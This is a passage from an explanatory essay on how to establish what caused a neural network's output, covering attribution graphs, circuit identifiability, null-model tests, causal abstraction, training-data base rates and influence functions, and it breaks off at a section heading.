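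Other checks gave less clear results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. The tests still support the division into paths, since suppressing the last-digit features left the features for approximate size mostly unchanged.

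The researchers also compared the graphs' predictions with the results of interventions on a larger scale. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers. The case studies were easier tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features together, and typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

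Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so someone trying to explain one particular answer from a model will probably get a less clear result than the one for Dallas.

Some failures have known causes. If someone asks what year the Second World War ended and offers three options, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to the letter next to the correct option. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the prompt used scrambled spelling to request malicious software, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from because error terms made up almost all the nodes on the scrambled words.

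Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers outside Anthropic can also make graphs for models with public weights, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). That announcement describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

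Tracing a network's computation with replacement models is more common in 2026, but its value as evidence is still unsettled. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include replacement models among the current tracing methods. They also propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and say it is unclear whether present methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

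### When a part belongs to the mechanism

The new mechanists, who explain a phenomenon by the entities and activities that produce it, need a rule for which entities to include. Carl Craver proposed one in 2007, called *mutual manipulability*. A component is relevant to what a system does if:

- it is a part of the system;
- some intervention on the component would change what the system does;
- some intervention on what the system does would change the component.

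For example, damaging a mouse's hippocampus makes the mouse worse at finding its way through a maze, and having the mouse run a maze changes the activity in its hippocampus. A computer's power supply fails the last condition as an explanation of why the computer gave a scan a particular label. Cutting the power would stop the computer from classifying scans, but replacing a fatty scan with a dense one doesn't change the power supply.

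The hidden unit that copies X₃ changes whenever X₃ does, but it fails the second condition because changing the unit would never affect the output. A successful probe shows that a component varies with the property in question, which is evidence only for something like the third condition. Patching tests both conditions at once, because an activation counts as relevant only if it differs between the two runs and that difference affects the output.

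The third condition takes some care to apply to a network. Changing the prompt is the natural way to change what the network does, but it changes the output through the components in between, so it is not a separate intervention on the output. In practice, the criterion therefore picks out components on a causal path from the prompt to the output. Almost every unit in a large network has some small effect along such a path, so mutual manipulability excludes idle parts but does little to shorten the explanation.

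The Texas features do well on the last two conditions. Replacing them changed the answer, and a prompt about a city in another state would activate other features. It is less clear whether they are parts of Claude, since they are strictly parts of the transcoder and each corresponds to a pattern across many activations in Claude. A pattern can be a legitimate component if intervening on it has the predicted results, as with the paired units in Geiger and colleagues' matching circuit. But which patterns the transcoder finds depends partly on chance in its training. Sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, find different features when retrained from a different random start, which Barez and colleagues list as a known problem.

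The connections between features are more doubtful than the features themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from a transcoder that works one layer at a time shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing one another. A graph from a cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated steps, so it is shorter and easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does contain these repeated steps, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

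Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a criterion for explanations rather than for a network's parts. They define mechanistic interpretability as giving model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks. A *model-level* explanation is about the network itself, and an *ontic* one refers to things that are really there, whether or not they help anyone understand. The seed that led a chatbot to pick "harbour" would not belong in such an explanation, because it is part of the sampler, not the network. A correlation between inputs and outputs would not belong either, because it describes no mechanism.

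An attribution graph is falsifiable, as the answer of 91 illustrates. It is also causal-mechanistic in form, since it lays out steps from the prompt to the output, but these are the steps of the replacement model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide a way to judge whether this matters. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the original model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate activations closely match the original model's at each layer, over some range of data.

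On a single prompt, the local replacement model meets this standard perfectly, because the error terms make every activation match. Meeting the standard on one prompt is not enough, since an explanation made entirely of error terms would also meet it. Over a wide range of prompts, the error terms no longer fit, and the replacement model without them matches only roughly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

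A replacement model could match the original perfectly on all realistic prompts and still use a different mechanism. The three-input network and the one that passes X₃ through, for example, give different outputs only when someone sets an input to a value it would not otherwise have had. Ameisen and colleagues say that their transcoder could likewise reproduce the original's activations without error in training and still have learned a different function. A graph of a replacement model therefore explains the original's output only for the steps that interventions on the original have confirmed. For the Dallas prompt, interventions have confirmed the step through Texas, but most of the other nodes and edges in a graph of this size are predictions that nobody has tested individually.

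## How much evidence a causal claim about a network needs

If a network is deterministic, patching one activation on one prompt changes the output in the same way every time. But researchers usually make broader claims, such as that a unit detects Texas, or that a model uses a certain group of units to complete sentences about capitals. They infer these claims from a limited number of runs, often after trying many units, so the claims can be wrong for the same reasons as any other inference from a sample.

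### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that were statistically significant predictors of the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes. If someone tests 1,000 of them and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant even if none of them responds to the photographs.

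The paper reports a similar result for a neural network. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They looked for correlations between the main patterns in each layer's activations and whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is less surprising than the salmon result, since random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing all the information about them. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network works out sentiment.

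The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result would change with other data, settings or random seeds, or it comes from running many tests without a correction.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between quantity and claim*: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, as when they cite a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network computes a property.

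The random BERT example combines the first and last of these. Estimation error also affects trained networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing examples with others that have the same meaning can substantially change the *circuit* a method finds, which is the set of components identified as responsible for a behaviour. More data should help with this, but not when several explanations would fit any amount of the same kind of data.

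### Testing against random networks

A *null model* is a network known to lack the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole method on many of them:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network with fresh random weights, and repeat the method on each.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

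p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely produce a score this high. If none of B random networks scores at least as high as the trained network, p is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. If two of 20 do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14.

The researchers applied the test to a trained BERT, using 100 random copies and 1,000 review sentences. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers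 lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that training had added information about location.

A network that fails this test may still use the property. Elazar and colleagues found that deleting part-of-speech information made BERT much worse at predicting words, even though some of that information would also be present in a random network. Random weights are a good control for testing whether training put the information there, but testing whether the network uses it requires a control that matches the intervention. Elazar and colleagues used such a control when they deleted an equal number of random directions.

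*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this second kind of comparison for circuits. Removing the large components that recurred across examples of a task lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks contained largely the same components, so we learn little from them about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. That variation matters less when explaining a single output, because different answers can depend on different units.

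### When either of two units is enough

Even if an explanation scores better than any obtained from a random network, other explanations may fit just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1.

When X is 1, the output is overdetermined, like the loan refusal. Someone who removed the two units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both changes the output to 0.

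A common way to test a circuit is to remove everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. A alone passes this test, and so does B alone. To separate them, someone has to ask what happens when a unit takes a value it would not normally have:

| | Output, X = 1 | Output, X = 0 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual network** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
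| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns leave three circuits tied. With the last two, only the circuit with both units matches the network.

The paper generalises this by defining an *interpretability task* as three choices: the questions an explanation has to answer about the network (*queries*), the explanations that researchers will consider, and a measure of error. Each explanation *e* then has an average error:

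L(*e*) = average over queries *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

A task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. The task above is not identifiable if the queries are only about the output for each X, but it becomes identifiable if we add queries about setting A or B. When some explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can rule out perfect explanations but cannot create new ones.

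Even when we know exactly how a network works, what caused its output on one run can depend on the definition of cause. In this network with X at 1, for example, A is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition but only part of one under Halpern's 2015 definition.

### Compensation after removal

A removed component may also have a backup that becomes active only after the removal. McGrath and colleagues named this the *hydra effect* in 2023, after finding that removing components they had identified as important could leave a language model's behaviour unchanged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes such compensation from cases where the unedited model already has several circuits.

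In a variation on the last example, unit M copies X, and unit K is 1 only when X is 1 and M is 0. The output is again 1 if either unit is 1. When X is 1, M is 1 and K is 0. Setting M to 0 changes K to 1, so the output stays at 1. But setting M to 0 while holding K at its actual value of 0 changes the output to 0, so M counts as a cause even under the 2015 definition. In the earlier network, holding B at its actual value would have kept the output at 1.

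K on its own also passes the usual circuit test, because it copies X once M is removed. The test would therefore identify K as the circuit, even though K is inactive on every ordinary run. Recording the unedited network's activations would reveal the mistake here. In a large network, the harder problem is knowing which of many possible backups to hold fixed.

### Competing circuits in trained networks

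Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that made no errors. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 consistent ways. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

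The number of circuit readings grew with the size of the network. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers were enlarged from two units each to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were found in the last few layers alone.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. XOR has only four basic cases, so matching all of them is easy, and two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. Still, someone explaining one output has even fewer cases to match, so the same test would rule out fewer circuits.

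Larger models appear to have the problem too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found signs of it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a standard demonstration would report, in language models from three families, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one of its experiments, setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so the choice affects more than presentation.

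Different networks can also do the same job in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all tracked, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones. In ten of the networks, the smallest set of units that carried this information in at least 90% of tests had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four. A correct explanation of one network's output may therefore be wrong for another network that gives the same output.

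### Causal abstraction and its translations

In a causal abstraction, such as Geiger and colleagues' matching circuit, a simple algorithm must give the same results as the network under corresponding interventions. Comparing the two requires translating the network's activations into values for the algorithm's steps and choosing which interventions to allow.

Researchers usually test a proposed abstraction by swapping values between runs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. The test goes as follows:

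1. Run the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, where the second person named is the giver.
2. Run it on another sentence where the first person named is the giver.
3. Find the part of the activations that supposedly records this difference, and copy its value from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would after the same change.

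The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Step 3 depends on the translation. The part in question may be spread over many units, so researchers train an *alignment map* to convert a layer's activations into new variables, then swap some of those variables. Most use a linear map that only rotates or reflects the activations. Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible non-linear maps, and reached 100% accuracy on the sentence task in language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

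They also prove that, under certain assumptions, *any* algorithm is an abstraction of *any* network that performs the task, if researchers can test only with values that arise from real inputs and can use any reversible map. The main assumptions are that every layer's activations differ from input to input and that every output is reachable from every layer. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a powerful enough map can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by working out the value that the algorithm needs and choosing new activations that lead to the right answer.

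The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out examples, so the maps had done more than memorise their training data. Linear maps behaved better. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

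Random networks are therefore a useful check on the map, and the linear map passes this check while the flexible one fails. But networks seem to store some information non-linearly, which a linear map may miss, and researchers have no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow. The objection about flexibility applies less to the Dallas result, because Anthropic trained its transcoder to reproduce activations, not to make the swap from Texas to California succeed.

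### Stating the quantity and the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask researchers to say what their experiments assume. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, separate validation from identification. A validation score tells a reader what changed when researchers intervened, while identification assumptions are what allow them to conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

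- The chosen components account for all the causal paths to the behaviour.
- The patch does not switch on a path that is normally idle.
- The score measures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The backup unit K breaks the second assumption. Setting K to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, although K never produces an output in ordinary use.

Lin and Liu want researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name their strategy for identifying the cause, and list their assumptions. Researchers would also test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a dedicated section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the people who classified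 those papers saw only abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one. The proposal doesn't depend on the count. A more serious weakness, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that researchers could meet the requirements with stock phrases.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be computed exactly. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations alters how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted.

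Joshi and colleagues consider such claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the claim specifies a change to an activation in a stored network, because anyone can rerun the same prompt with that change and look at the output. Their warning is fair for claims phrased in terms of concepts. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the danger" can't be tested until someone shows which change to the activations amounts to recognising danger.

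### Realism and explanatory virtues

A *mechanistic realist* holds that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not experiments have identified it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this may be true, but argues that a realist who claims to have found the algorithm needs evidence that rules out other algorithms.

Realists can answer part of this. Anyone with the weights already knows the full computation, so the uncertainty is about which simplification of it is correct. In the network with units A and B, the circuits with one unit seemed as good as the circuit with both only because the first test was too weak. Experiments can also distinguish algorithms that give identical outputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to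 10, using four methods based on sorting and two based on counting. They compared the networks' activations using a score that is near 1 when two sets of networks are indistinguishable. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is encouraging, but their comparison of how ordinary language models complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

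Others would choose between rival explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, qualities such as simplicity that supposedly make an explanation more likely to be true. *Evaluating Explanations* defends this approach, citing two published accounts of the same model that looked valid but contradicted each other. It concedes that simplicity has several meanings, so the explanation that mentions the fewest entities may not be the one with the shortest description or the one that comes from the shortest program.

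Simplicity gives no reason to choose between A and B, because swapping them leaves the network the same. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation. Worse, when the only evidence is the output for each X, preferring the simpler explanation means choosing A alone or B alone over the correct circuit, which contains both.

*Evaluating Explanations* also counts *fruitfulness* as a virtue, meaning success in predicting results that nobody had when they devised the explanation. Fruitfulness does favour the circuit with both units once someone sets A or B to an unusual value. This works because judging fruitfulness requires another experiment, whereas simplicity ranks explanations on the evidence already available.

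Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Whether uniqueness matters depends on the use. An engineer who accepts the circuit with only A can predict the output for every X, but she will fail if she tries to prevent an output of 1 by disabling A.

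## Base rates and correlations in the training data as causes of an output

An engineer who knows which units produced an output may still want to know why those units work as they do, which depends on the network's training. The first reply the woman with the mammogram might hear was that radiologists had labelled most of the training images resembling hers as dense. This could be a statistic about how common the label is among similar images, in which case the reference class problem applies. It could also be a causal claim that those labels shaped the weights, and that different labels would have changed her result.

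A base rate or correlation can hold in the training data without being a cause of the output. In the three-input network, X₃ always matches the target, but this correlation did not affect the weights, because we stipulated them.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is regularly followed by its effect. A *structuring cause* is what makes the triggering cause produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are why moving the mouse has that effect. When a network classifies a scan, the scan is the triggering cause, and the training data are among the structuring causes.

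*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains structuring causes with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop triggers the heater, but it would not have this effect without a standing condition, which someone created by wiring the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine. Training data act in the same way, because they cause the weights, which then stay in place.

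Ludwig also objects to explaining behaviour by structuring causes. When we ask why someone did something, we are rarely asking about the distant past. If we were convinced that a person had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what he did by his reasons. Similarly, if someone typed the density network's weights into a file by hand, the copy would classify the woman's scan as dense, and any correct account of which pixels and units were responsible would also hold for the copy.

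This shows that an explanation based on the weights does not need the network's history, but not that the history is irrelevant when there is one. Salmon's screening-off rule would exclude the history, because once the weights and the input are known, the training data no longer change the probability of the output. The same rule would exclude the child who threw a rock from the explanation of a broken window, once the rock's flight is fully described. On Woodward's account, both the child and the data remain part of the explanation if changing them would have changed the outcome.

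### Alice, Bob and the image classifier

In 2015, users discovered that one of Google's image classifiers often labelled Black people as gorillas. In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper bases a parable on this case. Alice identifies neurons and weights in the network that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the network as her hypothesis suggests, and it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the dataset contains very few Black people and suggests retraining the model on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem.

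The data did include too few Black people, but the two researchers and their results are invented. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the fix in use as of 2018 was to stop classifying anything as a gorilla.

Casper concludes that facts about circuits and facts about datasets are interchangeable for an engineer, who should value either only for what it helps her predict or fix. That is reasonable advice for engineering, but the two are not interchangeable as explanations of a single output. Bob's claim is about a structuring cause, and his evidence is the successful retraining. Before that, he had only a statistic and a plausible guess. The retraining mostly fixed the problem, but some photographs may have kept their wrong labels, and the shortage he noticed is not enough to explain those errors. Even for the photographs whose labels were corrected, Bob could not say what in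 the picture had led to the wrong label. Alice was trying to find that out, and she failed because her hypothesis was partly wrong, not because she asked a worse question.

### When a base rate decides the label

The same base rate can decide one output of a network and not another. Suppose a network sorts cases into A and B, and 90% of its training cases were A. Suppose also that it is *well calibrated*, meaning that of the cases to which it gives, say, a 75% probability of being A, about 75% are A. Its odds for A then follow Bayes' rule:

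odds for A, given the input = odds for A in the training data × P(input | A) / P(input | B)

The odds in the training data are 9 to 1 for A over B. If the input is three times as common among B cases as among A cases, the odds become 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1 for A. With balanced training data, they would have been 1 × 1/3, or 3 to 1 for B.

| Evidence in the input | Odds for A when 90% of training cases are A | Odds for A when 50% are A |
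|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 against A | 3 to 1, so the label is A | 1 to 3, so the label is B |
| 3 to 1 for A | 27 to 1, so the label is A | 3 to 1, so the label is A |

In the first row, the base rate determined the label. In the second, it raised the probability of A from 75% to about 96%, but the label would have been A anyway. "Most of the training cases were A" is true in both rows, so a reader can't tell from that statement alone whether the base rate was a cause of the label.

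Whether the base rate made a difference to the first row's label also depends on the base rate used for comparison. If 80% of the training cases had been A, the odds would have been 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3 for A, and the label would have stayed the same. It would have changed only if the share of A had been below 75%. A proportional explanation would therefore be that more than three quarters of the training cases were A.

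This reasoning assumes that the network learned the base rate during training. Developers sometimes give rare classes extra weight to prevent this, and the statistic would then be true of the data but would not have this effect on the network. The reasoning also assumes that someone could change the share of A without changing what A and B cases look like. If a hospital balanced its data by importing B scans from another hospital, the retrained network might learn to recognise the other hospital's scanner. If the retrained network then gave a different label, that would not show that the base rate had decided the original one.

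A very simple network could store the base rate in a single number. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, where 2.2 for the base rate plus −1.1 for the evidence gives 1.1. The network outputs A when the sum is positive. If the 2.2 is the output unit's bias, setting the bias to 0 leaves −1.1, and the label becomes B. The bias is the standing condition that the training data created, and editing it tests the same claim as retraining. In a large network, the effect of the base rate may be spread over many weights, so retraining is the more direct test.

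### Estimating the effect of word counts

Language models offer a good test of such claims, because researchers can count how often two names appear together in the training text and then ask the model how the two are related. Much of the early evidence was correlational. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) reported that GPT-like models did better at simple arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with how often the relevant names occurred together. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that a model recalled frequent facts better, but concluded that frequency alone does not determine what the model learns, and that other factors, such as when a fact first appears in training, may confound the correlation.

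Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate a causal effect without retraining anything. They gave BERT and similar models sentences with the last name missing, such as "Paris is the capital of", and considered three shortcuts that a model might take:

- repeating a name from an identical sentence in its training text;
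- choosing the name that most often goes with the phrase "is the capital of";
- choosing the name that most often appears alongside "Paris", whatever the sentence is about.

They drew a graph of what they assumed to affect what, and used it to decide which other factors, Z, to hold fixed. Pearl's *backdoor adjustment* then gives the effect of a factor X on a prediction Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = *z*) · P(Z = *z*), summed over the values *z*

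They compared cases with the same value of Z and averaged the results. For the third shortcut, X was whether a name was the one most often found with the subject, and Z was the rough number of times the two appeared together. They compared how often a model answered with the most frequent name and how often it answered with the second most frequent. They also included incomplete sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of", which a model that took account of the relation should not complete with "France".

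For the basic version of BERT, the estimated effects were 3.0 percentage points for identical sentences, 12.4 for the phrase and 18.5 for the subject. The effect for the subject was within half a point of zero in models with random weights, so it comes from training.

Elazar and colleagues never changed the training text, so to call the output an effect of the counts, they must assume that nothing missing from their causal graph affects both the counts and the predictions. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and untestable. "France" differs from the runner-up in other ways besides how often it appears with "Paris", and some of those differences could also have influenced the model.

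The average is also a poor guide to a particular answer. Across 25 versions of BERT, the effect of the term that appears most often with the subject was 57.6 points for capitals but 1.9 for places of birth. Elazar and colleagues introduce their question by asking whether a model would say that Barack Obama was born in whatever place appears most often with his name, but place of birth was one of the relations where this shortcut mattered least.

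### Changing the text and training again

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training text of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They used the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each test, they chose facts that the model had first learned during a short stretch of training, went back to the version from before that stretch, replaced some of the documents, and repeated the stretch.

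Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", lowered accuracy on the chosen facts. But accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer for the relation. When every document that mentioned either name was replaced, the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either test, so the replacements had not damaged the model in general.

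Documents that mention both names are therefore a cause of these answers but not the only one. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that documents from earlier stretches and chains of documents that link the names indirectly could also have contributed. The more drastic test is harder to interpret because it replaced 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, while the first test replaced at most 4.7%.

They also tried a much smaller change, swapping the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions and leaving the rest of the text alone. The retrained models were less likely to match pronouns to stereotyped professions. Because so little else changed, this result is stronger evidence about the cause than removing whole documents would have provided.

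Removing text always removes more than the fact in question. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a 2026 study of whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian, controls for this with a dataset that loses sentences at random but keeps every sentence that names a relevant subject or object. This separates the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text. Removing text about one fact can also improve answers about another. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that some models gave correct answers only after such a removal. They suggest, for example, that without text about Warsaw, "Warsaw" no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

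### Influence functions

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. *Training data attribution* estimates what would happen instead, and its best-known tool is the *influence function*, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to deep learning from an older branch of statistics. For a training example *z* and a test case *z*′, the influence is

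I(*z*, *z*′) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

L is the *loss*, a measure of how far an output is from its target. ∇L(*z*) lists how quickly the loss on *z* would rise as each weight increased. H, the *Hessian*, describes how these slopes change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Multiplying H⁻¹ by ∇L(*z*) gives the direction in which the weights would shift if *z* counted for less in training. Multiplying that by ∇L(*z*′) gives the resulting change in the loss on the test case, and dividing by the number of training examples estimates the effect of removing *z*. If the result is positive, removing *z* would raise the loss on the test case, so *z* had helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's own prediction as the target for the test case, so removing an example with a positive score should make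 the model less confident in that prediction.

A model with one weight shows how the estimate compares with retraining. Suppose the model outputs *w* whatever the input, its training targets are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is ½(*w* − target)². Training sets *w* to the average, 3. For the example with target 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The estimated shift from removing that example is therefore −3/3 = −1, which would make *w* equal 2. Retraining on the other two targets gives 1.5. With *n* examples, the estimated shift is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the actual shift, so with a million examples the difference would be negligible.

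The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions, and H may not have an inverse. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Researchers therefore replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the repaired formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. It approximates the *proximal Bregman response*, which starts from the trained weights θ₀ and looks for the weights θ that minimise

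(average change in outputs on the training data) + ε·L(*z*) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

With a negative ε, the search makes the network worse on *z* while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. The formula therefore describes what this network would do if it unlearned *z*. But *z* is a structuring cause only if a network trained without it would have behaved differently, and such a network can behave differently from one that unlearned *z*. For instance, it might have learned the same thing from a similar example later on.

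*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopted this reading when applying the method to large language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) likewise compares its estimates for groups of examples with the proximal Bregman response rather than with the results of retraining. Good agreement would show that the calculation is accurate, but not that retraining would have the predicted effect.

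### Training runs that differ by chance

Retraining is itself an uncertain standard. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that give different outputs for the same input. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even from runs with identical starting points, data and order, which they attribute to how the work was spread across many processors.

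*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a training example by how its removal would change the *distribution* of outputs over many training runs. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A method based only on averages would have ranked the second example too low.

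They use the same idea to defend influence functions against earlier reports that these functions fail to predict the effect of removing one example. That effect is tiny compared with the variation between training runs, so retraining once would be a poor test of even a perfect method. They also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. Their experiments support the defence, but some use small networks trained on concrete-strength data or handwritten digits, and a language model may behave differently.

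Random variation between training runs makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a network that labels a case A, and removing one example lowers this to 59.9%. Distinguishing the two rates with reasonable confidence would take about two million training runs with the example and two million without it. If removing a large group of examples lowered the rate to 40%, about 50 runs of each kind would be enough.

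The claim that one training example caused this network's output is hard to state precisely. It could mean that the same training run without the example would have led to a different output, but it may be impossible to repeat the run closely enough to check. It could also mean that the example changed the probability of such an output. That claim fits Woodward's definition of a cause, but it is about all the networks that training might have produced.

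### Influence scores for language models

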